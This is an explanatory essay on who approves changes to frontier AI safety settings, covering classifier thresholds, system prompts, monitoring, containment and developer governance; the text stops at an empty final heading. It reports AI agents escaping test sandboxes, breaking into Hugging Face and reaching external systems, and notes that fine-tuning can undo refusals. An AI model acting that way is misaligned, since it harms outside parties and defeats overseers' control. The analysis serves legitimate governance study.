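# Who should approve changes to the safety settings of frontier AI systems

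## What safety settings are and who approves changes to them

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with the software people use to reach it. Training determines most of what the model can do, but what it does for a particular user also depends on controls that the developer can adjust later. These controls make up the system's *safety configuration*: filters, rules about what to refuse, standing instructions, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and the isolation of models during tests.

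Developers change safety settings for ordinary reasons, such as an attacker finding a phrasing that gets past a filter, or a filter repeatedly blocking nurses and biology students. Someone inside the company decides whether to make the change. That decision can matter as much as the decision to release the model, because a model that could help with a weapon is much less dangerous with a working filter than without one. People disagree about who else should have to approve these changes.

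### What a developer can set

A *classifier* scores a request, or the model's answer, for how likely it is to break a policy. The *threshold* is the score at which the system acts, by blocking the answer, ending the session or sending the case to a human reviewer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes several ways to build a classifier. A developer can prompt an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful, train a model for the task, or use a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that works on the main model's internal activations instead of its text. In each case, the threshold is a number that can be changed in minutes.

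The threshold determines how many harmful requests the filter misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. In an invented example, a filter handles a million biology questions a day, 100 of them from people who mean harm. At one threshold, it catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 questions. A laxer threshold halves the wrongful blocks to about 5,000 but catches only 85. Whether avoiding 5,000 wrongful blocks justifies answering ten more dangerous questions depends on what the people asking them could do with the answers, which the classifier's accuracy figures do not measure.

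Refusals also come from the model itself. Developers train it on examples of declined requests and on ratings of its answers, so changing this behaviour takes more training and testing. The written rules can change much faster. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. Further training can also undo refusals, sometimes with just dozens of harmful examples, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) can therefore weaken its refusals without editing any rule.

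A *system prompt* is text that the developer, or a company building on the developer's model, places before every conversation. Anyone with the right permissions can rewrite it in minutes, and the change takes effect in the next conversation. The effects of rewriting it are harder to foresee than those of changing a threshold. For example, a line that asks a chatbot to lecture people less may also make it refuse fewer requests.

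*Access tiers* determine which users get which version of a model. A developer might give verified medical researchers working on vaccines a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, while the public keeps the standard one. Adding a customer to an existing tier means changing one account, though checking who the customer is takes longer. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, is the extreme case because the developer cannot recall the copies.

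Monitoring lets people or other software notice misuse or misbehaviour and step in, but it blocks nothing by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. A cut in monitoring is easy to overlook because the product looks the same to its users.

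*Containment* restricts what a model can reach while staff train or test it. Staff usually do this with a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), limited permissions and no internet connection. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job has an identity number, which the machinery that produces the model's output checks against a central list. A stopped job gets no further output. If the central service fails, every request fails. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that handles the volume of requests.

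A week of review adds little time to a retraining project, but requiring a week for every system prompt edit would halt the work or, more likely, lead people to bypass the reviewers.

### Loosening and tightening

A *loosening change* lets the system do more or reduces how closely people monitor it. A *tightening change* does the reverse. Tightening also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns of over-refusal, where a model becomes so cautious that it declines legitimate medical questions.

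It is not always clear whether a change tightens or loosens safeguards. A new classifier may stop more jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a safeguard) than the old one but miss more of something else. Deleting conversation logs sooner protects users' privacy but loosens safeguards, because investigators have less evidence. A developer can even loosen safeguards without changing a setting, by putting a stronger model behind the same filters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, addresses this last case by covering incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability.

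### Five rights over a change

Words such as "review" and "oversee" can stand for very different powers. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff, and "may" leaves open whether the group sees all of them. Five rights are worth keeping apart:

- *To be told.* The party learns of the change, before or after it takes effect.
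- *To advise.* The party gives an opinion before the decision, and the person deciding can set it aside.
- *To approve.* The change cannot go ahead without the party's consent. Silence is therefore enough to stop it, which is what makes this right stronger than a right to object.
- *To override.* A more senior party goes ahead despite a refusal, or stops a change despite an approval. An approval right is worth little if somebody can override it cheaply and without leaving a record.
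- *To review afterwards.* The party examines a change that is already in force. It comes too late to prevent the first harm, but the reviewer can see what the change actually did, where everyone earlier had to predict it.

One party can hold several of these rights, and its rights can differ from one change to another. For example, a party may reasonably have a veto over weakening a biological filter but only a right to be told about strengthening it.

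### Who might hold them

There are three main candidates for the right to approve changes to safety settings. The *internal safety owner* is the person or group inside the developer responsible for whether safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has such a post. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version of its safety policy to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. The *release owner*, often a product lead, is responsible for shipping the product and for how it performs with users, and so is likely to hear early from a scientist whose questions a safety filter keeps blocking. The *regulator* is a public body with legal powers over the developer. California and the European Union already require documentation from large developers.

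An *outside assessor* is an evaluator or auditor that is neither the developer nor a government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluators. OpenAI promised them access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The article describes the evaluators' tasks as examining and reporting, and does not mention a power to refuse changes.

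*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also lists deployers, standards bodies and researchers among the field's actors. Deployers are companies that build products on someone else's model. Many change settings by writing their own system prompts, but only within limits the developer has set.

### Six sample changes

Much of the disagreement about approval comes from people having different changes in mind. Six cover most of the range.

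(a) A developer makes a biological-misuse classifier less strict because it keeps blocking legitimate scientists. If the classifier scores how harmful a request looks, this means raising the threshold at which it blocks requests. The loosening applies to every user at once, including the few the classifier is meant to stop.

(b) An engineer edits a chatbot's system prompt, for example to make its answers warmer. The edit isn't intended to affect safety, and nobody knows whether it makes the chatbot more or less safe until someone tests it.

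(c) Vetted customers get a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, so that they can look for weaknesses in their own networks. This loosens the safety settings for a small group. Safety then depends on the vetting and on whether those customers can keep intruders out of their accounts, which is why the Frontier Model Forum suggests requiring good security practices from users with enhanced access.

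(d) Staff switch off the classifiers for an internal test. This is reasonable because testing the fully guarded system would understate what an attacker could get out of the model. For this reason, OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The change is temporary and no customer sees it, but the Hugging Face breach also happened during a test.

(e) A developer tightens a filter after an incident. The main danger here is delay. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a similar change in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during cyber testing.

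(f) A company amends its own published risk threshold. This doesn't immediately change any filter, but staff will judge every later change against the new threshold. Thresholds can differ greatly. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A company that replaced a threshold like the second with one like the first would stop counting many possible accidents.

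### What published frameworks provide

Published company frameworks leave the final decision inside the company. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes it, and the board may reverse it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds accountability provisions in all twelve company frameworks it compares, but describes them as oversight meant to encourage a company to carry out its own policy, which is much weaker than a power to refuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports. The frameworks say more about releases than about later changes to settings, but they do cover some later changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also applies to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable, such as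 enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant features. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI undertakes to update its report on a model covered by EU law when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. It also undertakes to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. Neither document names an approver for individual changes less significant than these. The closest provision is a security rule in the *Preparedness Framework* that more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, but the rule does not specify which people.

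These rules cover the six sample changes very unevenly. Change (c) could well count as a significant change in deployment conditions. Change (a) might too, if somebody judged that the existing report no longer described the filter. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, but only if someone raises them, and a prompt edit like (b) would rarely reach it. Change (d) is part of the testing that the framework prescribes. For (e), the group can use a fast track to handle a rapidly developing risk urgently. For (f), the group reviews the proposed amendment and leadership decides.

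OpenAI has recently added approvals earlier in a model's life. By November 2026 it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI also proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it treated full safety cases as an aspiration and was still writing the framework to codify the practice. These measures cover training runs, research jobs and stages of release, so none of them applies when an engineer relaxes a classifier on a product already on the market.

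## How conflicts of interest affect developers' approval of their own changes

Developers make the final decision on most changes themselves, so the people who approve a change work for the company that gains from it. When a developer relaxes a filter, it keeps the extra revenue, but if somebody then misuses the model, most of the damage falls on people outside the company. This can lead the developer to a different decision from the one that would be best for everybody.

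### The developer's loss and society's loss

Let G be what the developer gains from a loosening change, p the extra chance of serious harm that the change brings, and H the size of that harm in money. The developer bears only a share of the harm, s, through damages, lost customers and a lower share price. Its expected loss is s·p·H, so a developer that looks only to its own interest approves whenever

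G > s·p·H.

Society bears the whole of the harm, so it loses whenever

p·H > G.

Approving a change benefits the developer but harms society overall when the developer's gain is greater than its own share of the expected harm but less than the total. Suppose a change would earn the developer $20 million but has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, of which the developer would bear 10%. The developer's expected loss is $10 million, so it approves the change and expects to come out $10 million ahead. Society's expected loss is $100 million, five times the gain. The developer would have a selfish reason to refuse only if it bore more than 20% of the harm.

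The table keeps the same invented figures and varies only the chance of harm.

| Chance of harm (p) | Society's expected loss | Developer's expected loss | Developer's choice | Better choice for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | $1 million | Approve | Approve |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $10 million | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.3% | $300 million | $30 million | Refuse | Refuse |

In this example, society starts to lose once p passes 0.02%, but the change is in the developer's interest until p reaches 0.2%. The two thresholds always differ by a factor of 1/s, here ten.

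This calculation leaves out benefits to others, because G counts only the developer's gain. Suppose relaxing a biology filter is worth another $90 million to the scientists it blocks. The total gain is then $110 million, and the change is worth making even at p = 0.1%. Self-interest can therefore also lead a developer to keep the filter too strict, if it earns very little from those scientists.

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows p, which nobody does. An approver who estimates p at 0.05% when it is 0.1% will count an expected loss of $5 million instead of $10 million. Underestimating p by half therefore has the same effect on the decision as halving s. Making a company pay for more of the harm does not by itself correct its staff's estimate of the risk.

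### How the company's interest reaches the approver

Most approvers never do this calculation. They feel the company's interest through deadlines, pay, competition and the people they report to.

When a deadline is near, the harm from refusing a change is certain and immediate, while the harm from approving it is unlikely and may come years later. Equity also gives staff a personal share of the gains from launching. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, who estimates that the senior employees behind its safety policy are each worth $10 million or more, and often billions. That is an outsider's estimate, but even much smaller holdings would give an approver a financial stake in the launch.

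When a rival releases a model, a developer has more to gain from loosening a strict filter, because customers who dislike the filter can now go elsewhere. Governments that want their own country's developers to lead can feel a similar pressure. If an approver's manager is responsible for the launch, rejecting a change means disappointing the person who decides on the approver's promotion.

The developer also controls most of the evidence. It chooses the tests and decides how hard staff try to draw out what the model can do. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its log of policy changes that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Without them, a model can look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. It reported the lapse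 itself, but outsiders could hardly have found it.

Strict rules can make a developer's conflict of interest worse. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a capability threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI explains that this gave the company a reason not to make that declaration, and Anthropic offered this as an argument for rewriting the policy.

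### Experiments on biased judgement

These pressures can influence even an honest approver. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Everyone saw the same accounts, but half read that the company under audit had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

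The difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ significantly between the groups. But the manipulation was very weak. The auditors read a line of text about an imaginary client, with no fee at stake and nobody to face afterwards, and the consent form was even titled "Auditor independence and bias". Real auditors depend on their clients for fees, and outside assessors of AI systems may too.

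A second experiment separated the effect of pay from that of loyalty. Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, to negotiate the sale of a company. After advising their side, the agents privately gave the experimenters a valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to the one set by a panel of eight professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents gave $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million, even though the bonus rewarded accuracy. Agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a higher or lower sale price, also showed the bias, and the form of pay made no significant difference to it.

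The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the panel's. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their private valuations were within $1.5 million of the panel's, and only 25% were right.

These results suggest that a fixed salary may not be enough to protect a safety team's judgement. The team would still work alongside the people who want to launch, and in these experiments being assigned to one side was enough to shift private judgement. The experiments found no effect of pay, but the sums were only a few dollars, so this result is only weak evidence about equity worth millions. Staff judging a biological filter may also be more or less biased than the auditors were. But the auditors' bias appeared in a judgement call with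 no clear right answer, and estimates of p are nearly always judgement calls of that kind. In explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests could not show the risk was high either.

### Why disclosure may not cure the bias

One remedy is to let the developer decide but require it to disclose its interest, so that others can discount its judgement. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this in an experiment with 147 students. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested each jar's value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from a few feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was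 too high.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested an average of $16.48. Those who gained from high guesses suggested $20.16 when the estimators did not know of the conflict and $24.16 when they did. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice somewhat, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for estimators who did not know.

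Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate more because they expect their advice to be discounted, and because they may feel entitled to mislead someone who has been warned. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) add that disclosure can also affect the people receiving the advice. In their experiment, advisers earned a prize if the other person chose the worse of two lotteries. Of the people advised to choose the worse lottery, 52% did so when they did not know about the prize and 81% did so when the adviser had disclosed it. Disclosure made them trust the advice less, but they felt more uncomfortable rejecting it because a refusal would look like an accusation. The effect weakened when they could choose in private or after a delay. A board member who has just heard the chief executive admit to a commercial interest may feel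 a similar discomfort about refusing.

Other researchers have found, in separate experiments, that disclosure reduced bias when recipients got repeated feedback on the advice, when they could punish bad advisers, or when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these designs made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. In one, the advisers knew a narrow range containing the true value, so any advice outside it was plainly false. Cain ran the original studies and so has a stake in the dispute. Still, a developer's estimate of a small risk is much more like advice about a jar whose contents are uncertain than advice that can easily be proved false. A year without harm doesn't show whether the chance was 0.01% or 0.1%.

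Disclosure did help in one later experiment, when people could compare the conflicted advice with advice from someone who had no conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that this seemed to work only if both sources were labelled, the biased advice was clearly biased, and people received both pieces of advice together. For AI developers, this suggests that publishing a company's reasons for a change will do more good if an independent judgement of the same change appears alongside them.

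### Anthropic's change before Claude Opus 4

The pressures are easiest to examine where a developer has changed its own written rules. In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to make its first use of the ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of protections for models with more dangerous capabilities. The standard's protections against theft of the model's weights already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders in general, including employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

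Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision. It argued that theft of the model contributed little to the dangers the standard was meant to address, such as amateurs getting help with a biological weapon. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes policy text that still included ordinary employees, organised criminals and corporate espionage teams among the attackers to be kept out.

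Critics answered that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had the relevant access, and that criminals often get in through an employee's account. Some suspected that Anthropic changed the wording because it had been violating the old version. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported a second case from the same release. In 2023 the company had promised to define the next standard, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It had not publicly defined ASL-4, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated.

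Other evidence from the release favours Anthropic. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic wrote that it was applying ASL-3 as a precaution and had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed it. A company interested only in a quick launch could have argued that the standard didn't apply. Anthropic also committed to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

The timing of the change can't by itself establish Anthropic's motive. If Anthropic had honestly concluded that the requirement was stricter than the risk warranted, it would probably have done so while staff were preparing to apply it, just before the release. If it had found that it couldn't comply and weakened the requirement to keep the launch date, the change would have come at the same time. Either way, outsiders had only eight days to object before the model shipped. Internal records could help establish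 the motive, especially the date on which somebody first reported a gap between the requirement and the actual defences. A long series of changes would also help, if loosening clustered before releases and tightening didn't. Even then, the experiments on agents suggest that the people who approved the change could have sincerely believed their reasons and still been biased.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

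In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI announced that it may loosen its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI presented this provision as a response to shifts among the leading developers.

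A sound argument for such a clause is that removing a filter adds less risk if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model. In the invented example, p might fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. Society's expected loss would then be $10 million, below the $20 million gain, so the change would be worth making.

A rival's release also raises G, the company's gain from the change, because customers threaten to leave. The rise in G and the fall in p, the probability that the change causes harm, both push the company towards approving the change, but only the fall in p is a reason for society to accept it. The same company judges how far p has fallen. Of OpenAI's conditions for making such a change, the public acknowledgement is the easiest for outsiders to check. The others depend on OpenAI's own assessment, and its leadership makes the final decision. If several developers each reason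 that their own contribution to the risk is small, they can end up with much weaker safeguards than any of them would have chosen alone.

Anthropic wrote such a clause before OpenAI did. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. GovAI records that the second version, from October 2024, widened this to cover a rival that was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

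### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause when it could not keep risks acceptably low. It also moved the most demanding security measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. As an example of the last problem, it cited a RAND report, which found the strictest of RAND's security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that stopping while less careful developers carried on would leave it unable to do safety research.

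The blogger thezvi accepts that announcing Anthropic's policy change openly was better than quietly breaking the rules later, but considers the change a broken promise that people had relied on. Anthropic's employees had defended the earlier policy as a firm commitment. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He later replied that he had meant the policy clearly stated where the lines were, and that he had not promised they would never move. Another employee, Sam Bowman, said the company had misjudged how favourable conditions for policy and coordination would be by 2026. Thezvi also objects that the earlier policy allowed exceptions when a rival crossed the thresholds first, whereas Anthropic is now prepared to be the first to cross them.

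GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy at first, but ended up preferring an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular public reports on risk. They also note that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

On 10 February Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a documented case that it had dealt with the most pressing risks of a misaligned model. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy, removing that threshold and keeping only a higher one. The timing could mean that the company wanted to avoid the obligation, or that it had found the threshold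 impossible to measure. Anthropic had also committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which overlapped with the documented case, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some later revisions made the policy less convenient for the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, the power to approve the company's selection of external reviewers for its risk reports. By July the policy was in its ninth version in under three years. Because the rules change so often, who approves amendments to them may matter as much as who approves changes to safety settings under them.

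### Liability, reputation and staff pressure

Defenders of leaving approval with the developer can reply that the developer already bears much of the harm, and that the law could make it bear more. In the invented example, raising s from 10% to 30% would raise the developer's expected loss to $30 million, more than the $20 million gain, so it would refuse the change. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and a victim may find it very hard to prove that one altered threshold caused an attack. Liability also doesn't correct a biased estimate. If the approver underestimates p by half, the estimated loss is only $15 million and the developer approves the change. Moore and colleagues make a similar point about auditors. The client is familiar and close at hand, while legal punishment is distant and uncertain, so heavier penalties may do little to change judgements that people believe are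 unbiased.

Concern for reputation restrains developers faster when people can see the change. Anthropic says its original policy pushed it to build more accurate classifiers, which suggests that a public commitment can influence a company even when nobody can enforce it. The 2026 rewrite drew criticism for abandoning such a commitment. But when a developer relaxes a classifier threshold, there are no public documents to compare, so the change attracts criticism only if somebody notices its effects.

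Anthropic gives staff with regular clearance its unredacted risk reports, and it has widened the channels through which employees can report possible breaches of its policy. These measures are a check on a company that breaks its own rules, but a weaker one when the company amends the rules first, because there is then no breach to report. Many of these employees also own shares in the company and want the next model to succeed.

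Developers sometimes give up commercial gain for safety. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. Developers are most likely to hold back like this when a test or an incident has made the danger hard to deny. A change with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster gives no such warning. It will almost always turn out harmless, and each time the people who approved it will have some reason to think they judged it correctly.

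## Internal safety owners and who can overrule them

The people best placed to notice that a harmless-looking change is dangerous usually work on the developer's safety staff. At OpenAI, they advise the chief executive, who makes the decision. A committee of the foundation that controls the company can then intervene. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given their internal safety owners more formal power.

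### How a decision moves through OpenAI

If OpenAI wants to make its biological-misuse classifier less strict, and someone judges the change big enough to fall under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, staff first write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the product could contribute to severe harm, matches each to the safeguards meant to prevent it, gives the evidence that those safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The most important figure for this change is how many dangerous requests the less strict classifier would let through. For a new model, staff also write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do.

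The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the reports. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It may consult outside experts. Under the framework, it should aim for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group's chair makes any final decisions on its behalf.

The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster", so it can't stop a change by withholding its advice. It does approve the threat models, which describe how a severe harm might come about.

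The filibuster clause makes sense for urgent changes that tighten safety settings, because an advisory group could otherwise hold them up by failing to meet. But the clause also applies to changes that loosen the settings, where a delay usually does much less harm. OpenAI could have let leadership tighten settings without the group while requiring the group's advice before any loosening.

The framework lets the board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above leadership, see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. If the chief executive overrules the group, colleagues should therefore be able to find a record of it. OpenAI promises to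 share its reasoning for major deployments with the public, but does not specifically promise to publish the group's disagreement.

Making sure that the safety group sees harmful changes can help much more than improving its judgement, as an invented example shows. Of 100 harmful changes that would loosen safety settings in a year, 40 reach the group, which objects to 30. Leadership overrules six of those objections, so the process stops 24 changes. If the group objected to all 40 and leadership still overruled one objection in five, the process would stop 32. If all 100 changes reached the group and it still objected to three-quarters of them, the process would stop 60 at the same overrule rate.

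### What the board committee can stop

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter, and the nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring and agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI had given a series of undertakings. The most detailed on safety are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed:

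- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI must send that contract to the attorney general.
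- On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the committee's members may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get on AI safety and security.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

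The committee's power to stop a release that the thresholds permit is especially useful when the company writes those thresholds itself. If leadership raised a threshold so that a new model fell below it, the committee could still refuse the release. The committee can also demand safeguards, but the memorandum gives it no power to order a release that the chief executive has refused.

It is less clear whether the committee can block a change that loosens the safety settings of a product already on the market. The approval right covers actions relating to safety and security, which the memorandum links to the company's "processes and practices" for developing and deploying models. This could mean that relaxing the biological classifier needs the committee's consent or, more narrowly, that the committee approves the procedure for changing classifiers and leaves each change to the staff. The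 contract might settle this, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, observes that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets the scope of these rights.

Even the broad reading helps only if the committee learns of the change. The memorandum entitles the chair to whatever the company's board receives on safety, and to the information regularly shared with that board. If nobody tells the company's directors that an engineer has changed a threshold, the chair won't automatically find out.

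Delaware obtained similar promises. One is that the company will put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not also sit on the company's board. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told reporters that the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). He also called it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee the company.

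### How the committee has used its powers

The best evidence that the committee acts comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that he had met no pushback. Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works, but he was testifying in court, and the coalition that quotes him is critical of OpenAI. His account doesn't identify the delayed models or the committee's concerns. It also concerns releases, where the committee knows that a decision is coming.

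The Hugging Face breach involved a different kind of decision. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack. Not For Private Gain, which assembled this sequence largely from OpenAI's disclosures, could not establish whether anybody had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the breach, but that review comes after the decisions that might have prevented the attack.

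Lack of time may be part of the difficulty, since the committee consists of part-time board members. The coalition also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone specifically to help it oversee the company. The nonprofit could probably fix this, because the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and services the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. But staff on loan from the company might have to scrutinise colleagues they will later work for again, so the committee would be better off with at least a few staff of its own.

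The committee's independence from the company is also incomplete. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline for appointing a second, Kolter was still the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The others had duties to both organisations. Two directors who had recently joined both boards run businesses that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. This gives them a commercial relationship with the company they oversee, though it does not show that either gave way to the company on a safety question.

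California's attorney general sued both the OpenAI foundation and the company in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. An important question in judging the committee is how many of these incidents it knew about at the time.

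### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has given its internal safety owner a stronger position, at least on paper. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decided whether safeguards met the required standard, and they informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment. If the decision required both of them to agree, the officer had a veto, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. The Trust's newer power to approve external reviewers lets it influence who examines a risk report, but not whether a model is released or a filter is changed.

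Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff prepared a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, an early sign of dangerous capability. Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council then had to review and approve the plan. A council that must approve a plan is harder to bypass than one that only advises, but its independence depends on who appoints its members and whether an executive can overrule it.

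| Developer and rules | Who advises | Who approves | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board |
| OpenAI, undertakings to California (October 2025) | Not specified | Safety and Security Committee, for the company's safety and security actions | The committee can halt releases |
| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | Internal and external experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate override; board and Trust informed |
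| Google DeepMind, framework of February 2025 | Staff who draft the response plan | Internal councils | No separate override |

### Who can change the rules

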